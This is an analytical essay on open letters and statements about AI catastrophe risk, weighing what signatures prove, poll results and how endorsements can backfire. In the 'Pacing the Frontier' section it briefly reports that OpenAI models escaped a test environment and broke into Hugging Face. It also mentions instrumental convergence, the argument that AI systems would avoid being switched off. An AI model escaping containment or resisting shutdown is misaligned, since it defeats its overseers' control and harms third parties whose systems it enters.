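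The extinction statement's signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Agreeing that extinction deserves priority did not commit them to anything, whereas a six-month pause would have interrupted their companies' main work. Critics have drawn less flattering conclusions about their motives. Comparing the two lists doesn't prove that the wording made the difference, because the organisers may have approached different people and opinion was changing quickly that spring. One person's different responses to the two texts are better evidence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi recalls refusing to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but happily signing the extinction statement.

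He also thinks the pause letter weakened the statement that followed it. For years afterwards, he writes, opponents used the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023. This is one participant's impression, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. If he is right, a demanding text can expose even people who refused to sign it to ridicule.

### What a signature is evidence for

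A statement's wording also affects how much a signature should move a listener. Suppose that 95% of AI researchers would sign a mild statement if catastrophe were a serious prospect, and 90% would sign it even if it were not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so ten independent signatures from researchers picked at random should multiply a listener's odds that catastrophe is a serious prospect by only about 1.7. Suppose instead that 30% would sign a stronger statement if the danger were real and 10% would if it were not. The ratio is then 3, so one signature should move the listener more than ten on the mild statement.

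These percentages are invented, and organisers approach people likely to agree, so real signatures are weaker evidence than the figures suggest. But the comparison shows why a long list of signatures on a mild statement is poor evidence for a strong claim. LeCun's signature on the 2015 letter shows that he favours research into making AI reliable. A speaker who listed him among eminent people worried about AI catastrophe would mislead her audience.

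People sometimes report a statement in stronger words than its signatories accepted. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* had a headline about top scientists warning that the risk of extinction from AI is "on scale with nuclear war". The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war. Someone could accept this while thinking the risk from AI is much smaller, for example if they thought it deserved priority because so few people were working on it.

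CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made a larger exaggeration about the July 2026 letter. It reported that staff had urged the American government to slow the pace of AI development, when they had asked for help in developing the means to slow it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. She quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause.

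A speaker can avoid this by saying what the signatories agreed to. "More than a thousand employees of AI companies want governments to be able to slow AI down" is accurate and still surprising. If the speaker leaves out "be able to", a listener who looks up the letter will find that the signatories agreed to less than she was told.

### A prohibition and a wider coalition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably.

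The call to prohibit superintelligence was demanding, yet it drew what the Center for AI Safety called the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Signatories included Prince Harry and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, an adviser on AI to the Pope, and the musician will.i.am.

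Most of these people don't build AI and would lose little from a prohibition, so wording that is hard for a laboratory head to sign may be easy for a bishop or an actor. A stronger text therefore changes who signs as well as shortening the list, and this affects the kind of endorsement the speaker gets. Will.i.am's opinion is very weak evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligence. But the evangelical leaders can offer their followers approval from within their own group, which a list of professors can't provide.

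The total number of signatures is harder to interpret. The Institute has published totals of 71,390 and 134,015, presumably at different times, and the lower figure includes 5,000 from another group's petition. Members of the public could sign, and nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined. The total shows that tens of thousands of people felt strongly enough to sign, but it shows almost nothing about what share of experts or of the public agrees.

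Dean Ball, who by July 2026 was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected to the statement. According to thezvi's account of the dispute, Ball argued that a real prohibition would need a global body with alarming powers, and that he couldn't see how research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". He said he would have stayed silent if the text had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, guessed that the organisers had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. If so, these softer terms gave Ball something new to object to. thezvi doubts that Ball would have stayed silent, and I know of no way to test this.

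Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied to Ball that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". On this view, a statement establishes that people want something, and lawmakers work out the details later. Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. They disagree partly about what signatures are for, since a statement can create common knowledge and still be useless as a draft law.

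### "Pacing the Frontier" and the heads of laboratories

Ball did sign the next statement, "Pacing the Frontier," which appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Ball said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan. The milder request probably helped persuade him, though the break-in and his job may have mattered too.

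*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the launch-day list, which has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter were anonymous. The signatories included chief scientists and alignment researchers, but also a recruiter and an account executive, so the total is a count of insiders rather than experts. By early August, it had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

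Unlike most signed statements, the open letter from AI lab employees lets us estimate how many people could have signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a calculation based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. A speaker therefore can't use the letter to claim that most employees of AI companies are worried. The employees who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree with it, since many may not have seen it or may avoid petitions.

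The signatories had very different views, as The Decoder noted. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and looked forward to coexisting with many superintelligences. Both could sign because the text asked only for the option to slow down.

Soares thought the letter was progress but too soft. Its opening line calls a better future "not guaranteed", which he considered a feeble way to describe a dispute among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

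thezvi liked that sentence better but thought the word "stop" would have cost the organisers many signatures. In his view they had made the text about as explicit as they could without losing support, and had left the risks ambiguous on purpose. Neither man claims to know who rejected which draft, so this is informed guesswork. For a speaker introducing the subject, Soares's complaint matters even if the organisers chose well. A newcomer who reads the letter by itself may conclude that the problem is computer security.

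Company leaders soon went further than the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. In September the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. Unlike a professor, a chief executive can slow some of the work himself, so listeners can compare his words with his company's actions. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Because the pause delayed OpenAI's own work, it may be better evidence of his concern than any signature.

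The letter's vocabulary also spread. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a joint statement that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). That is a much stronger claim than the one the employees had signed. The statement suggests that the letter gave politicians a useful phrase, but it doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's mind, because these politicians were already concerned about AI.

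### What polls can show about the effects

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran the best-known poll on any of the five statements. On June 2 and 3, 2023, days after the extinction statement appeared, it showed the text to American adults recruited online. After adjusting the answers of 2,407 people statistically to represent the whole country, it estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed.

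This is impressive support for a sentence about extinction, but the poll can't show how much of it was due to the signatories, because there was no comparison group of similar people who saw the text under different conditions. If nobody famous had signed, 59% might still have agreed, or only 45% might have.

Rethink Priorities also asked in both April and June how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Reported worry changed little, if at all. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen adult in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no difference. However, many respondents may not have heard of the statement before the June poll, and someone who accepts that extinction deserves priority needn't worry about it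 every day. The comparison is weak evidence against a large effect on daily worry, and provides very little evidence about effects on belief.

The estimates of extinction risk are even easier to misread. In April, 66% of respondents called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, when respondents had to give a percentage chance of it happening by 2100, the median was 15% and only about 13% answered zero. Because the two surveys asked the question differently, this apparent change is weak evidence that the statement affected opinion. A respondent who means "1%" might well choose "not at all likely" from a list.

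A follow-up, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. The researchers sorted the comments from the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fall under several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
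| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to comparing AI with other dangers. Many people thought the comparison with nuclear war was absurd, and others said climate change was more urgent. Organisers had good reason to mention familiar dangers, but respondents who took the sentence to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war then had another claim to reject. Rethink Priorities points out that these respondents might still support action on AI. The objection was more common among younger people (43.3%) than older people (27.8%).

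More famous names might not help much with this objection. Hinton's expertise bears on whether AI could escape human control, but much less on whether that matters more than climate change. An endorsement seems better suited to someone who thinks the idea comes from films, but only about ten of the 342 mentioned science fiction. None of the themes concerned the signatories. These results are tentative because the sample was small and unweighted, and people don't always know why they disagree.

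The main poll related to the superintelligence statement came from its organisers. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The Institute released the poll together with the statement, so respondents answered before the list of names was public, and the 64% measures support for the idea without the signatories. Asking the same question again afterwards would have given imperfect but useful evidence of whether the names changed opinion. Tegmark summarised the poll by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but this doesn't follow from the 5% figure, because a person can reject the existing lack of regulation without opposing the race.

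The September 2026 polls described earlier were about pauses and company behaviour rather than the text of "Pacing the Frontier". In one of them, most adults said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown, so the laboratory heads did reach people, but it is unknown whether they persuaded them. The longest series of comparable answers gives little reason to think so, since concern about AI in daily life barely changed between 2023 and June 2026, even though the superintelligence statement came out during that period.

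No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see one of these statements with or without its signatories, though one would be easy to run. If Rethink Priorities had shown the names to a random half of its 2,407 respondents and hidden them from the rest, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a six-percentage-point difference in agreement. Detecting a one-point difference would take roughly 38,000 people in each half. A null result from an ordinary-sized poll would therefore rule out a large benefit from famous signatories but not a small one, and the experiments that changed the name on a message found very small effects.

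## How endorsements backfire

Experiments suggest that a famous name adds only a little to a message, so even a fairly small harm could outweigh the benefit. That harm might come from the endorser's motives, other experts, party politics, money, or the listener's own lack of understanding. Only the political harm has a good experiment behind it. For the others, we have to reason from polls, press reports and research on other subjects.

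### Suspected self-interest

A listener who hears that the head of an AI company fears his own product may wonder what he gains by saying so. Critics have two main answers.

One explanation for AI companies' warnings about AI is that they advertise the product. In The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender said of the extinction statement that such fears make the product seem powerful enough to wipe out humanity. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the appeal to investors, who would expect a technology that can destroy the world to be worth a lot. The other explanation is that companies want rules their rivals can't meet. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" for this purpose, and Yann LeCun has argued much the same, according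 to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

Both charges spread in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Anthropic was about to go public, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". In Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), the financial analyst Harrison Rolfes said the big companies were using safety to protect themselves from smaller competitors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's AI testing agency, noted that the companies wanted to set the terms of their own audits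 and choose the auditors, and weren't asking for more oversight from that agency.

The two charges need different evidence. If talk of extinction were good advertising, we might expect Jensen Huang to join in, because his company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the industry. Instead, he complains of excessive alarmism. But his complaint isn't evidence against the charge about rules, because Nvidia benefits from having many customers and would lose from regulation that left only a few.

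The share sale doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows what the price would have been without the warnings. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that the warnings might force Anthropic's bankers to lower the price or postpone the sale, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not list its own shares that year because of "everything happening with safety". Anthropic went ahead in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to a hostile opinion column, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026). That was a record, but less than the $2 trillion people had talked about in September.

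A better reply is that people with less to gain say the same thing. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony posted on openparliament.ca, that the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate it to promote their products. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he wasn't entirely disinterested.

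Some people who warn about AI are openly hostile to the companies building it. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless just before its share sale. They included Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Max Tegmark, who urged investors to think twice. People trying to promote Anthropic would be unlikely to do that. But Tegmark also accused the company's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting of it to investors in private. His support for the claim that AI is dangerous therefore does nothing to restore the executives' credibility, and a speaker who quotes both him and Dario Amodei may have to explain why one thinks the other is a hypocrite.

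If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* argues that nobody can learn whether AI will kill us by debating the schemes of corporate executives, so people should judge the arguments on their merits. This is logically right, but it is an awkward reply from a speaker who has just cited an executive's fear as evidence, because the executive's motives then matter a great deal.

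Distrust of AI companies doesn't prevent concern about AI, and it may add to it, since a danger seems worse in the hands of people one considers reckless. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of adults distrusted the leaders of AI companies and 73% worried about human survival, so at least 47% must have done both. The Straits Times reports similar views, with 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thinking that slowing down would be good, against 13% who thought it would be bad. The polls don't measure whether the same warnings would have persuaded more people if they had come from someone else.

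Campaigners who often meet this charge advise speakers to quote scientists and avoid chief executives. Geoffrey Hinton is the usual choice because he left Google partly to speak freely about the risk. The advice fits the Yale experiment, in which distrusted sources seemed to matter more than trusted ones. However, a speaker who follows it gives up the striking fact that people building the technology say they are afraid of it. She could still use that fact by acknowledging that a chief executive may have something to sell, and then quoting someone who doesn't.

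### Experts who disagree

Suppose a newcomer accepts that "experts are worried" and then sees Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, say on television that the worry is misplaced. She may conclude that the person who told her experts were worried misled her, or that nobody knows anything.

The best-known critics reject different claims. LeCun denies that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, and thinks engineers will be able to build limits into whatever systems do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also has a low opinion of language models, but he is more worried about AI. He signed the 2023 pause letter and has urged Congress to regulate AI. When OpenAI and Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, he told reporters, according to Daily Sabah, that it looked like "pre-IPO marketing". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging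 app Signal, objects mainly to treating a future catastrophe as the priority. She says the real danger is already here, in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. A newcomer who only counts the experts on each side will count all three as opponents, but Marcus's criticism is poor evidence that AI is harmless, and someone could agree with much of what Whittaker says about the present and still fear an AI catastrophe.

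Surveys suggest that most researchers are somewhere between LeCun and Hinton. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Most invited researchers did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey also predates nearly everything that alarmed people in 2026.

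The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026, without citing a survey, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole human species. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% over several decades and still sensibly deny that it is imminent.

A smaller 2025 survey by Severin Field offers a partial explanation of the disagreement. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might look for arguments. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain LeCun's position, since he knows the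 arguments well and rejects them.

Speakers like to quote estimates higher than the median researcher's. Hinton has said 10–20%, and Amodei as much as 25%. Axios adds that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas most people would hear it as the failure rate of an aeroplane. If a speaker presents such figures as the view of the field, a listener who looks up a survey will see that they aren't. "Researchers in one large survey typically said about one in twenty" is less dramatic but much harder to refute, and LeCun's skepticism doesn't contradict it.

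In a 2014 survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists reduced support for environmental policy. But the listener will probably hear of LeCun anyway, so this is a weak reason to keep quiet about him.

How a speaker brings up the disagreement seems to matter. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found that messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than messages that gave only one side, while those that raised an objection without answering it were less persuasive. A speaker who mentions LeCun should therefore also say what he believes and why she thinks he is wrong. If she can't, mentioning him may make her less persuasive, though I think she should still tell her audience that he disagrees.

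### Party politics and personal disgrace

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how this affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021 Zhang showed a random half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement, and the other half a notice about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump. The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of reading about the endorsement.

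| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| Asks for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Humans are causing climate change | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The fall of 0.85 is large enough to take a typical Trump supporter from the middle of the group to about the 20th percentile in trust. The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement gave Biden supporters little extra confidence, and it did not noticeably change anyone's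 opinion of the candidates.

Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran Zhang's analysis and tried several alternatives. They still found a loss of trust in *Nature*, but the evidence that Trump supporters also lost trust in scientists in general was weaker. Zhang notes that he questioned people only once, so the effects may not have lasted.

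The result in the last row may be the most relevant to a speaker on AI risk. Participants read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate. Trump supporters who had just learned of the endorsement were about as likely to believe in human-caused climate change as those who had not, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. So the endorsement lowered their trust in *Nature* without measurably changing their belief about the climate. This is only moderately reassuring, because most Americans had settled their views on climate change long before. A newcomer to AI risk has no settled view, and may decline to read anything from a source she associates with the other party, as many of Zhang's participants did.

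Zhang also found that the damage was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse anyone as among those who had been sure it would. Bernie Sanders's politics are well known, so listeners learn little about him from his support for an AI law. A scientific institute would risk much more by backing a candidate because of his views on AI. Endorsing a policy seems safer. In a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, a climate scientist who advocated particular policies lost little or no credibility.

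Elon Musk signed the pause letter and later became one of the most divisive figures in American politics. No published experiment appears to have tested whether his name now helps or hurts a warning about AI. The nearest evidence is *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), in which economists at Yale estimated that Tesla would have sold 67–83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 without his political activity. They also estimated that this activity raised other makers' sales of electric and hybrid cars by 17–22%. Many buyers apparently rejected Musk's company without rejecting electric cars, which resembles what happened with *Nature*. If the comparison holds, Musk's name would mainly hurt groups that people identify with him. But car buyers can see that other companies make electric cars, while a newcomer who has heard about AI risk only from Musk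 may not know that anyone else believes in it.

The evidence on Sam Bankman-Fried is even weaker. Before a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, the cryptocurrency billionaire had given money to AI safety work and was the most famous supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. No experiment seems to have measured how his disgrace affected belief in AI risk, but it did give critics of AI regulation material for attacks. They now use the movement's name as an accusation, and Wilcox calls it a "bizarre, left-wing ideology" while tracing grants from one of its main donors to groups that discuss AI risk. We can't tell how much of this comes from Bankman-Fried's crimes and how much from ordinary hostility to regulation.

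The usual remedy for partisan association is to name people from both sides. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were all fighting for the same thing. A listener can see from such a list that her own party hasn't rejected the idea, which is useful when the president has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax". The list might also put off someone who dislikes all four. It is harder to plan for an endorser's disgrace, since no one knows who will be next. A speaker can only make sure that her case doesn't depend on any one endorser.

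### Paid messengers

Social proof depends on the endorsers having made up their own minds. If a listener learns that someone paid for their apparent enthusiasm, she has reason to discount it, and perhaps to wonder what else was arranged.

Campaigners now spend heavily on online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced creators, who had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular YouTube science channel, and the episode drew 1.8 million views. Hank Green, the channel's star, said in a statement that he takes the various views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

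Green's remark counts both for and against the arrangement. It suggests that the money paid for time on a subject rather than a declaration of belief, just as the fellowship set a topic but left the conclusion open. But a viewer who took the episode as a sign that Green was alarmed would have been wrong, and might feel foolish on finding out.

No study seems to have tested how viewers react to learning that a campaign paid for a video about AI risk. Research on commercial sponsorship is the closest substitute. Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled experiments on sponsored content in 2020 and found that disclosure makes people more likely to recognise advertising and somewhat less favourable towards the brand and the source. But the experiments mostly compare disclosure with no disclosure, and a campaign with active opponents can't count on its funding staying unknown. If the campaign doesn't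 tell viewers about the money, Sacks, who already speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", may do so.

Coxon's resignation shows how endorsements can backfire even without evidence that anyone paid for an opinion. His post drew more than 170 million views. Later that month the news site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a communications firm that represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been trying to book interviews for Coxon on September 9, the day after the post. On the same day, a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered "Not at all". The partisan site RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treats this as proof of deception. It also reports that he told The Washington Post he had worked with no organisation before posting, and had gathered about ten people in a group chat to spread the message.

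The dates are compatible with that explanation but fit poorly with "not at all". As Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out, the investigation doesn't show that he invented his warnings. The firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, who is known for her research on AI's present harms, which makes it look more like an ordinary publicity firm than part of a plot. Hiring a publicist, or accepting help from one, is normal for someone who suddenly gets a lot of press attention. If Coxon had said he had just started working with the firm, there would have been very little to report.

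Creators could do the same by naming the sponsor at the start, saying what the sponsor asked for, and giving their own opinion even when it differs from the sponsor's. The sponsored episode would probably have been more credible if it had included Green's scepticism.

### Borrowed belief

An endorsement may also persuade a listener without giving her the reasons. If she accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe because Hinton says so, she can only cite him when a colleague asks why anyone would build a machine that wants to kill people.

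The psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis studied a similar weakness in 1961. They chose beliefs that almost everyone held and nobody had needed to defend, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Students who had read only arguments in favour lost much of their belief when it was later attacked, while those who had first read some objections with answers kept much more of it. AI risk is not such a widely shared belief, so a newcomer will meet objections sooner. But the experiment suggests that adding more supporters to the list won't protect the newcomer's belief, while going through one or two objections might.

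Endorsements from within one community can also look more independent than they are. After Coxon posted, a network of researchers at non-profits quickly amplified him, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He said he had made the decision to leave himself, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He had spent his early adulthood among the London "rationalists", where AI risk is a familiar subject, and he described his post as saying in public what researchers discuss in private. An outsider who saw dozens of alarmed posts that week might have taken them for separate judgements.

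The earlier example of experts who had all read one book showed that shared sources weaken agreement as evidence. There is also a simple formula for how much they weaken an average. Suppose a number of experts, *n*, each estimate the chance of catastrophe, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent experts:

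*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If experts' judgments have a correlation of 0.1, ten experts are worth about 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2, and a thousand are worth 9.9. The total never reaches ten, however many more sign. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who worry about AI, so 0.1 is only an illustration, but it shows why one expert from outside that group could add more than nine hundred more from inside it.

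Some of the overlap is easy to trace. Musk and Altman both publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, soon after it came out. Hinton says he became alarmed in 2023 after comparing how digital systems and brains learn and share knowledge, so adding his opinion to Musk's probably provides more evidence than adding Altman's.

Copying also makes people surer than they should be. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density. When the students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate, yet the students grew more confident.

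A newcomer can still reasonably defer to other people. Most people who accept that vaccines work couldn't defend the claim against a determined critic, but they are right to accept it. Deference does harm when people pass on a borrowed opinion as if it were their own finding, because the next listener then counts it as separate evidence. Some forecasters avoid this by giving two estimates, one based only on their own reasoning and another that takes other people's views into account. A speaker can similarly say which parts of the argument she has checked and which she takes on trust. She can also ask which part the listener finds least convincing.

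## Why a smaller claim is easier to accept

If one claim follows from another, it must be at least as probable, because it is true whenever the other is and may be true in other cases too. If building superhuman AI would probably end in human extinction, and somebody might build it, then the danger deserves priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The reverse doesn't hold, since a much lower probability of extinction could also justify that priority. A listener can therefore consistently give the priority claim a 40% chance of being true and the extinction claim 4%, but she would be making a mistake if she gave the extinction claim the higher number.

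### How far the smaller claim supports the larger one

Now suppose a speaker convinces this listener that AI does deserve priority, and she learns nothing else. She can rule out the 60% of cases in which it didn't. When the larger claim implies the smaller one, Bayes' rule reduces to a division:

new probability of the larger claim = its old probability ÷ old probability of the smaller claim

Her belief in the extinction claim should rise from 4% to 10% (4 ÷ 40). That is real support, but she should still think the claim is 90% likely to be false.

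The formula also shows that the more readily a listener would accept the smaller claim, the less her agreement raises her confidence in the larger one. If she was already 95% sure of the smaller claim, accepting it fully would raise the larger one only from 4% to 4.2%. If she had given the smaller claim 10%, accepting it would raise the larger one from 4% to 40%.

The bottom of the ladder fits this calculation less well. A person could think that today's AI systems work perfectly and still expect a superhuman one to kill everyone, so the extinction claim doesn't strictly imply that present systems fail. Such failures support the extinction claim only to the extent that we should expect them more if it is true than if it is false. Most new software has faults, so ordinary chatbot mistakes are probably hardly more likely if the claim is true. Stranger failures might be better evidence, but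 listeners might find them harder to believe.

A more probable claim doesn't always seem more probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, although adding the invasion could only make the prediction less likely. A story about how something could happen makes it easier to imagine, and newcomers often struggle to imagine an AI catastrophe. So a detailed account of one might persuade someone who would have dismissed a shorter claim that is more likely to be true.

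### Ranges of acceptance and rejection

Carl Hovland, who had run the Yale experiment on credible sources, later developed social judgment theory with Muzafer Sherif. *Social judgment* (Sherif and Hovland, 1961) argues that a person has a range of positions she can tolerate around the one she prefers. Her latitude of acceptance, as usually defined, contains the ideas she finds reasonable or worth considering, and her latitude of rejection contains those she finds unreasonable or objectionable. Between them is the latitude of noncommitment, where she has no strong reaction (First Look, *Social Judgment Theory*). A newcomer might accept that chatbots make dangerous mistakes, have no view on whether AI deserves the same priority as pandemics, and reject the idea that it will kill everyone.

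The theory concerns how people hear a message as well as whether they agree with it. A listener tends to perceive an acceptable position as closer to her own than it is, which Sherif and Hovland called assimilation. She tends to perceive an objectionable one as further away than it is, which they called contrast. If a speaker says that AI deserves priority alongside nuclear war, one listener might hear this as "companies should test their products better" and agree without changing her mind. Another might hear "there is a 5% chance of catastrophe" as "we are doomed".

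Sherif and Hovland developed the idea partly from work on physical judgments. In a 1958 experiment with Daniel Taub, people lifted a series of weights and rated how heavy each one was. When they were given a reference weight close to the top of the series, they rated the others as more like it. When the reference weight was much heavier than anything in the series, they rated the others as lighter. Their paper, *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, suggests that opinions might behave similarly. Someone who expects peaceful atomic power in five years might move to six or seven on hearing that experts expect it to take at least ten. Under other conditions, he might reject the experts' forecast and hold his own more firmly. The forecast example was only an illustration, and judging weights is very different from revising a forecast.

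A 1957 study came closer to ordinary persuasion. In Oklahoma, which still banned the sale of alcohol, Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Sherif played people with different views on the ban a speech that mildly favoured drinking. Listeners whose views were close to the speaker's mostly thought the speech fair, while committed prohibitionists tended to call it propaganda.

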